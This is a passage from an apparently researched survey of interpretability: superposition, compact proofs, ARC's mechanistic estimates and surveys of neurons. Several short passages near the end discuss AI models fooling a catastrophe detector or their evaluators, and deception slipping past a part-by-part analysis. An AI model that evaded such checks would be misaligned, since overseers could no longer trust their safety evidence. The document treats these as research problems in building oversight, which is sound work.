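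The smallest case shows why sparsity has this effect. Suppose a model has one dimension for two equally important features, each active with probability p. If the model drops one feature, the squared error is p/3 − p²/4. If it gives them opposite directions, ReLU sets the inactive feature's negative reading to zero, so errors arise only when both are active, and the squared error is p²/3. When the features are always active, dropping one gives the lower error, 0.083 against 0.333. At p = 0.01, dropping one gives an error of 0.0033, a hundred times the 0.000033 from sharing the dimension. Elhage and colleagues trained such models across a range of sparsities and importances and found sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, sharing a dimension and dedicating one, much as the calculated errors predict.

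Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, scaled the model up to 10,000 equally important features, with 50 active on average. Below a critical width, the trained model left some features out, although nothing distinguished them from those it kept. Above that width, it represented all of them. The critical width grows as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active, so it depends far more on how many features are active at once than on how many exist. Here the formula gives about 265, times a constant of order one. When some features occur more often than others, the model is more likely to leave out the rare ones. A layer might therefore not represent a property that rarely appears in training, in which case an inventory of the layer's neurons or directions would miss it.

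The experiments that bear most directly on neurons put an activation function on the hidden layer. Elhage and colleagues gave one such model ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron encoded a single feature. As sparsity increased, neurons became polysemantic, and once features were active 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, one for each feature, so each neuron helped encode four features. These results come from the best of a thousand training runs at each setting. The task also doesn't require the hidden ReLU, and the trained models bypass it where possible.

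A second task, computing the absolute value of each feature, avoids that weakness. An exact solution uses two neurons per feature, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons could compute only 20 features exactly. The network had 40 neurons for 100 features. Each neuron encoded one feature when features were active at least 30% of the time, and all the neurons were highly polysemantic when features were active 0.1% of the time. In between, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several minor ones. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, so a description based on top examples would seem clear but be incomplete, as with the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B.

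One arrangement in these models shows how a description of a neuron can mislead even when its weights are known. The neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and writes to output A with weight ½ and to output B with weight 2. When A is 1 and B is 0, the neuron's activation is 2, so it sends the correct value of 1 to output A but also sends 4 to output B. Taken alone, the neuron seems to make output B rise strongly with A. In the full model, a different neuron pushes output B down whenever A is positive, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero. The neuron's effect on the model's output therefore depends on another neuron, which a description of this neuron alone would not mention.

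*Compressed Computation* (2025) argues that experiments of this kind cannot easily separate true computation in superposition from what it calls compressed computation, because the hidden layer is smaller than the input. Elhage and colleagues themselves say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

### When features remain readable

Storing a feature is of little use unless later layers can read it. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks how many dimensions a model needs so that a dot product recovers every feature to within an error ε. There are m possible features, k of them are active, and their directions are random. For any one set of active features, and with no other noise, it is enough to have

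d ≥ (2k / ε²) · ln(2m / δ)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With a million features, 50 active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%, this comes to about 7,600 dimensions.

That result concerns a set of active features chosen without regard to the directions. For the readings to be accurate for every possible set at once, the number of dimensions must grow roughly with k² instead of k, according to bounds that Vompa credits to Garg and colleagues. This is because interference from a typical set has mixed signs and partly cancels, while in the worst set it all has the same sign and adds up. A model's features can therefore be readable on nearly every input it receives and still be badly misread on some.

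Superposition might be one source of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such inputs closely followed the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a similar model, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, to argue that superposition and vulnerability each affect the other. Elhage and colleagues were more cautious, because adversarial examples also have good explanations that do not involve superposition.

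Features can also be read by methods other than a dot product. Nonlinear methods can recover any k active features out of m from about k log(m/k) dimensions. Vompa infers that language models could pack features more densely than any linear method can detect, and it counts the encoders of standard SAEs as linear methods. If so, a list of directions could be incomplete for much the same reason as a list of neurons.

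### Computing with shared neurons

Networks also have to compute new features from old ones. Theorists usually study a simple task, computing the logical AND of pairs of on-off features. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives the AND of two features exactly and has a single clear meaning. But this method needs one neuron for each pair, so 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how neurons can jointly detect pairs of active features. They connect each neuron to a small random subset of the features and set its bias to −1, so that it activates when at least two features in its subset are active. A neuron connected to features 3, 17, 42 and 80 therefore responds to any of six pairs. To find out whether 3 and 17 are both active, one averages the activations of all the neurons connected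 to both. Those neurons differ in their other connections, so false alarms mostly average out. Together, the neurons reveal with small error which pair is present, although no single neuron does.

If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons a single layer needs grows roughly as √m for m features. For deep networks, the construction adds layers that clean up accumulated error, and the required width grows roughly as m^(2/3). The features must be on-off, only a limited number can be active at once, and in the deep case the proof allows failures on a negligible fraction of inputs. The results also describe what happens as m becomes very large, so we can learn little from them about a layer of any particular size. In the simplest version, where the inputs are not in superposition, the proof uses a width proportional to the eighth power of log m. For 1,000 features that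 is about five million neurons before any constants, ten times as many as using one neuron for each pair of features. A tighter proof might need far fewer.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, supply a limit in the other direction. Their network has to compute a chosen list of m′ ANDs, and different settings of its parameters must be able to produce any such list. The number of possible lists is so large that specifying one takes about m′ log m′ bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, and if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, then n must be at least about √(m′ log m′). Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. For 10,000 neurons that is around ten million, leaving aside a constant. Merely storing features has no such limit, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions is exponential in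 n. (Hänni and colleagues can use fewer neurons because computing the AND of every pair is one fixed task, so the weights do not have to specify a list.)

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit, with about √m′ · log m′ neurons. It gives exactly the right output on every input with a fixed small number of active features. The network's size grows with the number of active features, v, by a factor of v · 2^v, which is 8 for two features and about 21 million for twenty. The construction shows that a network can be both thoroughly polysemantic and provably correct.

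A sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of features readable, even though it has not been trained to use them. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that finding a concept in a model's activations is weak evidence that the model uses it. This applies whether the concept lies along a neuron or along a direction.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

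Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons could also be polysemantic without superposition, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways this could happen.

The features might be rotated relative to the neurons. If one feature lies along the sum of two neurons' activations and another lies along the difference, both neurons respond to both features. But there are only as many features as neurons, and a rotation of 45 degrees separates them perfectly. No rotation can separate five features in two neurons. Training could leave features rotated because it stopped at a good but imperfect solution, or because two features occur together so often that one neuron can serve both. The computation may also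 require a mixture. One way to multiply x by y is to use the identity 4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)², and a neuron that helps compute the first square becomes active when either number is large. Someone looking for a neuron that represents x or y alone would call it polysemantic, though x + y may be the natural feature.

Features might also not be directions. If they were, scaling up all of a layer's activations equally should strengthen the features without changing which ones are present. The post cites work by the AI company Conjecture in which scaling the activations of one layer in an image model changed the model's label for a picture from "cougar" to "fire screen". According to the post, most behaviour can probably still be explained without features that aren't directions, given how well linear methods work.

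The most extreme possibility is a compositional code. Twenty on-off neurons can form about a million patterns, and a network could in principle assign a different one to each of a million memorised facts. Each neuron would be active for about half of the facts, and there would be no intermediate structure to find between single neurons and the full pattern. Known constructions of such codes need weights so precise that training probably wouldn't produce them, although something similar might happen when a model memorises a lot of unstructured data.

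How researchers should deal with unreadable neurons depends on which explanation is right. If features are only rotated, undoing the rotation leaves no error term, so a complete account in which each unit has one meaning would be possible. SAEs suit superposition, but because they represent features as directions, they could miss a nonlinear or compositional code. The post does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and it says superposition probably causes a substantial share of polysemanticity. A different kind of rival explanation is recursive generalization, the researcher Nick Cammarata's term for a neuron that starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training.

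### Whether large models are in this regime

Nobody can directly measure how much superposition a large model has. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* notes that an exact measurement requires knowing the true features, which researchers know only in toy models. Sparsity is uncertain for the same reason. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse, and they find it unclear how strongly the success of SAEs in finding understandable features supports the hypothesis.

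At intermediate sparsity, the toy models contain neurons that each represent one of the most important features, alongside highly polysemantic ones, so the models do not predict that every neuron will be unreadable. When some features always occurred together, the toy model gave them nearly perpendicular directions. It tended to make features that never occurred together share a dimension, pointing in opposite directions. If real models do the same, the features active in one narrow kind of text might interfere very little with each other. An explanation of the model's behavior on such text could then be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model, but any guarantee based on it would cover only that kind of text.

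The theory counts against single neurons as the units of explanation, but it does not show that low-level explanation has to fail. Other candidate units include directions and small groups of neurons. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) divides the weights instead. In the toy model, a column of W matters only when its feature is active, so the natural parts are matrices that contain one column and are zero elsewhere. The pentagon has two hidden units but five such parts, one for each feature. Elhage and colleagues describe a network in superposition as a noisy simulation of a larger, sparser one in which every feature has its own neuron. On that description, readable low-level parts exist even if the actual model's neurons are not among them.

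### Meaning as a property of the whole

Holism about meaning gives a further reason to doubt that individual parts of a model have meanings of their own. It is the view that an expression's meaning depends partly on its relations to other expressions in the language. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that language models embody such a view. They are trained on text alone, and they place words with similar uses near each other in a high-dimensional space. Two models with different numbers of dimensions can still place the same words near each other, and researchers would then say that the models capture the same meanings. On this view, meaning depends on the distances between words. A rotation changes every coordinate but preserves those distances, so no single coordinate carries meaning by itself.

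SAE features seem to challenge holism, but Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that they need not. If a model represents "king" by adding together features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, then word meanings look like combinations of basic parts. One might think they must be, since an SAE rebuilds the model's activations by adding up its features. In Grindrod's analogy, every English word is printed on its own sheet of paper, and each sheet is cut into ten columns. Many columns are interchangeable between words, so one can rebuild the words from a stock of columns, but the columns are not parts of what the words mean.

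The features are also often unlike basic meanings. Grindrod looks at how an SAE for a small model represents the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby Dick*. The most active of the four main features responds to "grow" and its inflections, which is close to being the word itself, and another responds to "-ing" endings. A random sample from a larger model includes features for air conditioning systems and for pilot credentials. Some SAEs have up to 34 million features, far more than the words they would have to explain. Grindrod concludes that holism survives, provided the features are countable.

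The reply is a convincing objection to the claim that SAE features are the atoms of word meaning. It is a weaker objection to using them in interpretability, because a feature for air conditioning can help explain a model's output without being a basic unit of meaning. Grindrod also takes no position on whether the picture of meaning in language models is correct. Holism is a bigger problem for enumerative safety, because a label on a listed part is useful only if it stays accurate regardless of what else is active.

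## Guarantees proved for small networks

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how very small trained transformers find the largest number in a list, and used that mechanism to prove how accurate the models are over every possible list. This is a strong method in the sense described earlier, but it offers little direct support for explaining neurons because the models have no MLP and therefore no neurons.

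### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 models, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible lists of four numbers, about 16.8 million, and each model saw less than 2.5% of them in training. The models reached an average accuracy of 99.92%.

Each model has a single attention head between the embeddings and the final matrix. The head gives each number in the list a score, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to average information about the numbers. Increasing a number by one raises its score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by e^1.24, or about 3.4, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. For the list (12, 50, 7, 52), the head gives 52 about 92% of the weight, 50 nearly all the rest, and 12 and 7 almost nothing. It then raises each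 number's output score in proportion to its weight, so the model outputs 52. This copying step is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but that matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one list in 7,000.

The theorem is that a model's accuracy is at least b. Its proof combines a program that calculates b from the weights with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, b never exceeds the true accuracy. A researcher who misunderstands the model will therefore get a weak bound, but the theorem will still be true. A similar misunderstanding can make a description of a neuron false, because no such proof guarantees the description.

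### Trading length for tightness

The simplest proof runs the model on every list. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the model, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. Gross and colleagues use the number of operations to measure the proof's length.

Knowing how the parts of the model fit together shortens the proof. The head outputs a weighted average, so if the model scores 50 above every other answer on certain simple lists, it also does so on mixtures of those lists. For example, the proof can certify the list (10, 20, 50, 30) by checking only lists that contain 50, end in 30, and otherwise use only copies of 10 or only copies of 20, such as (10, 10, 50, 30). It treats the last number separately because the model answers from that position. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the list is. The proof also assumes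 the worst ordering, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because position hardly affects these models.

A still shorter proof relies on the head giving more weight to larger numbers. Numbers far below the maximum get so little weight that the proof can treat them as a group and assume the worst case within the group each time. If a list contains a number too close to the maximum for this shortcut, the proof counts the list as a failure, even if the model answers correctly.

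| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check simple lists only (cubic) | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers (sub-cubic) | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores by their main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Also avoid multiplying the attention matrices together | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the exhaustive one, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more. The last two proofs save almost no computation overall. They reduce the computation needed to check the attention scores, but still require multiplying out the matrices for the copying step, which Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound.

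Much of the lost accuracy comes from splitting up quantities that depend on each other. Suppose one effect varies from 0 to 10 depending on a number in the list, and another always cancels it. Their worst cases, taken separately, are 0 and −10, which add up to −10, even though the true total is always 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one effect into the calculation for the other before splitting them. Without this step, the 70.2% guarantee falls to 34.9%.

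The main pattern in the attention scores is typically about 620 times as large as the next one. Models where the main pattern is more dominant tend to get better guarantees from the same type of proof. Even for the proof strategy with the clearest trend, though, this dominance accounts for only about 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source. A good explanation should lead to a short proof of a tight bound.

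The method also works on longer lists. For lists of twenty numbers, running the model on every possible list would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

These guarantees cover every list, including untested ones, but they allow errors. For lists of four numbers, the cubic proof leaves about 790,000 lists uncertified, while a typical model fails on only about 13,000. Someone trying to make the model fail could choose from the uncertified lists. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues left the rounding errors of real computers to later work.

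### How small errors add up

The model multiplies four matrices to produce its attention scores. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, which left four remainders that look like noise. In the model they studied most closely, the product of these remainders changes the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. Increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the noise is harmless.

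This is hard to prove without multiplying the matrices, which is the step that takes the most computation. One quick bound multiplies their sizes instead, where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sizes are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10. Their product is 1,932, and multiplying by a further √2 gives a worst case of 2,732. This is about 1,500 times the true value and six times the whole range of scores from 0 to 63, so a proof that used it would guarantee nothing. A better inequality lowers the bound to 97, using computation proportional to the number of weights. Doing some of the matrix multiplications lowers it to 5.67.

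The quickly computed bound is so high because it allows for the worst case, in which the remainders line up. If their entries were unrelated random numbers, each of the three multiplications would reduce the expected size by a factor of √32, since the matrices share a dimension of 32. The product's size would then be about 1,932 / 32^1.5, or 11, and its measured size is about 12. Assuming unrelated noise therefore gives nearly the right answer with almost no computation, but it does not prove a bound. Gross and colleagues suspect that such errors often fail to compound for no short, human-readable reason, and suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with heuristic ones.

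### Estimating behaviour without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is developing this alternative. A heuristic explanation describes a network's structure in a form that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's behaviour. The algorithm assumes that quantities are unrelated unless the explanation gives a reason to think otherwise. ARC now usually calls the result a mechanistic estimate.

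ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold. If each has a probability of one in a million and they are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ samples. But if the conditions have a common cause and always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. A proof would have to rule this out. ARC thinks that whenever such an estimate fails, it fails for a structural reason that a better explanation could include. Even if that is true, an estimate based on an incomplete explanation could be badly wrong, so heuristic explanations do not provide guarantees in the sense used here.

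ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen inputs resemble the ones already seen. For instance, suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, its known structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs tried. Sampling would estimate the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ until someone found a reason for the pattern. This caution matters if a model might behave well only on the inputs that people are likely to test.

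Since 2025, ARC has organised its research around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation, if it is given a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the network's list of weights. For the method to be practical, finding the explanation should also take no longer than training the network.

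Progress so far is mostly on networks with random weights. In 2025, ARC reported an algorithm, with a proof sketch, that competed with sampling in experiments on random MLPs. It also reported partial results for two-layer MLPs in which only the second layer is trained. ARC has since announced more general methods for related problems and a public contest to improve its estimates for random MLPs. This work advances estimation, but random networks contain no learned mechanism to explain. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview from 2026, an ARC researcher admits that the team does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem in finding learned structure and using it in estimates.

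In *Returning to ARC*, also from 2026, ARC's executive director describes the research as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

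### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The family that ARC has studied longest consists of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons after each. Their task is to give the position of the second-largest number. (These neurons are not in an MLP, but each applies ReLU to a weighted sum, so they are close relatives of MLP neurons.)

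| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in sequence | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC showed that the plane of possible inputs divides into six regions, and that in each region the network compares a multiple of one number with a multiple of the other. The network can make mistakes in only two of the regions, where the multipliers should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

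ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by counting surprises in bits. A yes-or-no check counts as one bit, and finding two multipliers equal to within one part in 2,048 counts as eleven. The surprises in the explanation total about 40 bits, which plausibly matches how much selection training needed to produce the network. Checking every region would fail for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

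In the 432-parameter network, ARC found good descriptions of five neurons. Neuron 2 holds approximately the largest number seen before the latest one, or zero if all of those were negative. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum, or zero if it does not. After the sequence 3, 5, their activations are about 3 and 2. If the next number is 4, they become 5 and 0. The other three neurons compute related quantities, including the maximum with one particular number left out, which helps find the second-largest.

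These descriptions are much more precise than typical labels for language-model neurons because they give a formula for the activation. But they do not explain the network as a whole. Most of the other eleven neurons have dense connections that ARC could not untangle, and the approximation errors grow as the formulas become more complex. ARC also hand-built a network with 22 hidden neurons that uses the same idea and reaches 99% accuracy, but it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design.

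ARC's standard is stricter than many purposes require, because a person could understand the network's general strategy without being able to calculate its accuracy of 95.3%. But a guarantee depends on how often the strategy fails, and ARC's account of the 432-parameter network does not yet include that. ARC says it would be a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as random sampling does.

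### What these explanations are made of

The compact proofs use the weights, products of weight matrices, and the dominant directions in those products. Descriptions such as "the head attends to larger numbers" helped the researchers find the proofs, but the program that calculates the bound does not use them. Gross and colleagues remark that most of their proofs contain little about what the model is doing. Much of the useful insight has the form "this quantity varies more along one axis than another", and only the shortest proofs use something like "the model pays more attention to larger tokens".

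ARC's estimation algorithm for random MLPs starts from the statistics of the inputs and estimates the means, variances and correlations of the neurons in each layer in turn. It needs no labels, and the correlations are essential because neurons act together. ARC expects explanations of large models to be in a formal language, possibly as long as the model and just as hard for people to read. Descriptions of individual neurons play a large part only in AlgZoo, where they are formulas.

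The overview shares Segerie's view that examining a model one part at a time can miss deception. According to the overview, a useful decomposition would need parts that are simple and also unable to combine to produce a bad outcome. This is a much stronger condition than each part having a single meaning.

### From small networks to large models

Size is a serious obstacle, mainly because the cubic proof depends on one attention layer feeding directly into the output. Large models have many layers, with MLPs and rescaling steps between them, so the shortcut about mixtures of lists no longer applies. Each layer also gives unexplained noise another opportunity to compound. The number of inputs is less of a problem. Ignoring constant factors, the proof would take about 10²¹ operations for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a list of 1,000, fewer than were used to train GPT-3. Gross and colleagues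 planned to extend the approach to a one-layer transformer with an MLP, and said that whether it could work for larger models was an open question.

Another difficulty is that nobody can write down the distribution of inputs to a deployed language model, whereas every list in the toy task is equally likely. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs from samples, because they haven't been optimised to fool anyone. Training might have optimised the model to fool people, so ARC wants to analyse the model without extrapolating from samples.

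It may also be impossible to recover a model's mechanism from its weights after training. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its output for each input. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, no feasible study of its neurons would explain how it works. Ordinary training probably does nothing so extreme, but a method meant to work in the worst case must allow for it. ARC therefore hopes to build explanations during training, by recording structure as it forms.

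### Stating what to prove

For the toy task, the correct answer is the maximum of the list, so "correct" has an exact definition. Gross and colleagues can in principle prove bounds on any aspect of performance that has a formal specification, but safety has no such specification. Researchers can specify narrow properties, such as never producing a certain string, yet a model could satisfy many of these and still cause harm that none of them covers.

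ARC's proposed substitute is a catastrophe detector, such as a group of AI systems that investigates each output and returns 1 if it looks catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is then precise: the probability that the detector returns 1. But a model more capable than the detector might find harmful outputs that the detector accepts. A perfect estimate, or even a proof that the detector never returns 1, would then be little evidence of safety.

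The overview calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. Its author wants a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world by how good they are, even if it is too slow to use. The function would have to distinguish actions that improve the world from actions that merely persuade the user that it has improved. He suggests relying on the judgement the user would eventually reach, but that is also hard to define.

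ARC has considered avoiding the problem by looking for cases where a model scores well for the wrong reasons. Developers would then need to explain the normal reasons instead of fully defining safety. The overview's author says that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture, and that he cannot begin to explain how it would work.

Descriptions in words could matter more here than inside the proofs. To prove that a model never asserts something it represents as false, for example, researchers would have to specify which internal states count as representing a claim as false. The specification might refer to neurons, directions or larger patterns. If it picked out the wrong states, even a valid proof might not rule out lying.

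## Surveys of what neurons respond to

Researchers can't tell from theory how many neurons in a real network have a meaning that people can state, so they have examined large numbers of them. They usually collect the inputs that activate a neuron most, and a person or another model briefly describes what those inputs have in common. In the more careful surveys, they also score the description by how well it predicts the neuron's activations on other inputs. Estimates of the share of interpretable neurons range from under 2% to about 90%, and much of that spread exists because researchers counted different things.

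### A neuron for cats and cars

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. Many of its neurons seemed to detect something recognisable, and the weights between neurons seemed to work as small algorithms that a person could follow. For example, one neuron detects cars by adding up evidence for windows in the upper part of its view and wheels in the lower part.

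Some neurons did not fit this picture. The most famous is neuron 55 in layer 4e, one of the later layers, which responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues used an optimiser to generate images that activated the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, and the researchers concluded that these had nothing in common.

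*What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, gives the reasoning behind such a test. If the neuron responded to sleekness, the generated images should include other sleek things, such as snakes or ferrets. According to the explainer, experiments on neurons of this kind found only cats and cars. The test is fair because it could have revealed a shared property. But an optimiser finds the strongest activations, so the images may never include things that activate the neuron moderately.

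One layer contained a neuron that detected cars and little else, but much of its signal went to neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. Since the network could represent cars separately, the mixing looked like a way of saving neurons. Olah and colleagues called it superposition, and Elhage and colleagues later built their toy models to study how it could arise.

### Labelling every neuron in GPT-2 XL

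Three years later, Cammarata helped OpenAI automate the work. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) covered all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. Leike described this project as a trial of automation. It processed each neuron in three steps.

1. GPT-4 read a few passages that activated the neuron strongly, along with the activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. It then wrote a short explanation.
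2. A second copy of GPT-4 saw only the explanation and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of some other passages. Half of these activated the neuron strongly, and half were random.
3. The researchers computed the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, and used it as the score.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. The square of the score is the share of the variation the explanation accounts for. Only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) scored at least 0.7, so their explanations account for about half of the variation or more.

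A description can be largely right and still miss this threshold. Suppose a neuron is fully active on 8 tokens in 100 and silent on the rest. A description that covers only one of the neuron's meanings might match 4 of those 8 tokens and no others, which would score 0.69. If the neuron is instead active on only 4 tokens, a slightly too broad description that matches all 4 plus 8 others would score 0.55.

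A neuron therefore counted toward the 1.7% only if it followed a pattern that showed up in a few passages, GPT-4 noticed the pattern and stated it briefly, and the second copy successfully turned that statement into numbers for every token. Explanations written by human contractors also scored poorly, so GPT-4's skill at writing explanations was not the only problem, although GPT-4 still made the predictions in those cases.

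The choice of test passages also made a large difference. When the researchers scored explanations only on strongly activating passages, 7,196 neurons (2.3%) reached 0.7, compared with 732 (0.2%) when they scored the same explanations only on random passages. Random passages are harder because a neuron is inactive on most of them, so a few wrong predictions lower the score a lot.

The figure is best read as a low estimate, made with 2023 tools, of how many neurons have a short description. It does not measure how many are polysemantic, because a neuron with more than one meaning could still pass, like the high-scoring one in Gemma 3 270M. The study also checked some explanations by altering the neurons, which provides a different kind of evidence from predicting activations.

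### How the strongest examples mislead

Before any of this automation, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that the theme in a unit's top examples can depend on the text searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They found the sentences that activated a single unit most in one collection of text and saw a clear theme. In a different collection, the same unit often showed a different theme. A researcher who used only one collection could have confidently given the unit a label that was wrong or badly incomplete.

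Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the narrowness of text collections. Similar sentences form clusters in BERT's representation space. If one sorts sentences by how far they lie along some direction, the top of the list tends to come from whichever cluster extends furthest that way, even if the direction has no special connection with that cluster. The top sentences then share a theme because they are neighbours. A different collection contains different clusters and so yields a different theme. They found the same effect for directions that combine many units. The units they studied were entries in the representations that BERT passes between its layers, not hidden units of an MLP, so the result may not hold for neurons in the narrower sense. The warning about method still applies, since most surveys of MLP neurons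 start from the same kind of list.

One protection is to look at a neuron's whole range of activations. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up to *Zoom In*, did this for the neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. The researchers sorted images by how strongly they activated a neuron and classified the images at each strength. Weak activations came from edges and angles, as expected if the neurons detect curves by combining smaller pieces. The researchers concluded that any secondary function would have to be rare. This is much better evidence than a list of top images, but it took a great deal of work and covered only one family of neurons. For neurons in general, the images that cause the strongest activations tend to have more in common than images from across the whole range.

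### "Already clean"

Cammarata's early work left him pessimistic about the field's prospects, according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) argues that he and much of the field had misread the evidence. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. His main claim is that a network's own neurons and circuits are its readable building blocks, so researchers can study them directly instead of first training a second model to untangle them.

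Cammarata begins with the cat-and-car neuron. After looking again at images he had seen hundreds of times, he concluded that the neuron responds to a single thing, a V shape, found in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* also lists V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes. Cammarata reports more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by several kinds of object.

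If pool tables and bullet trains activate the neuron, then the LessWrong explainer was wrong to say that such neurons respond only to cats and cars. But "V shape" may still be too broad a description, like the vague one that scored 0.55. Collars, rooftops and the letter V also contain the shape, and the description is too broad if most of them don't activate the neuron. According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. Varying shape and object independently could separate the two accounts. A plain V on a white background would show whether the shape alone is enough to activate the neuron, and a cat whose outline forms no V would show whether the shape is necessary.

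The results for InceptionV1's last layer bear more directly on superposition. Almost none of that layer's neurons were interpretable in the original model. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of them are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data. He attributes the earlier confusion to weak tools and to architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow".

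If this result holds up, it suggests that the unreadable neurons were not an inevitable effect of having too few neurons. It is weaker evidence that superposition was never there. A layer that overflows seems to have more to represent than it has neurons for, which is the condition that produces superposition in toy models. A better architecture might therefore have removed the superposition by leaving the last layer with less to represent.

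### Growing offshoots

Cammarata attributes the remaining mixtures to recursive generalization, in which a neuron's first meaning leads to related ones, which lead to others in turn. In his example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, because they would miss "diy", which connects the two.

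In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Cammarata contrasts two explanations for why a neuron responds to several things. Generalization groups similar things together, while superposition groups unrelated things because they rarely occur at the same time. He says that he helped propose both explanations, and that he and the field backed the wrong one. If the grouping follows similarity, a person reading the model can use each meaning as a clue to the others, but if it is arbitrary, knowing one meaning is little help in finding the next.

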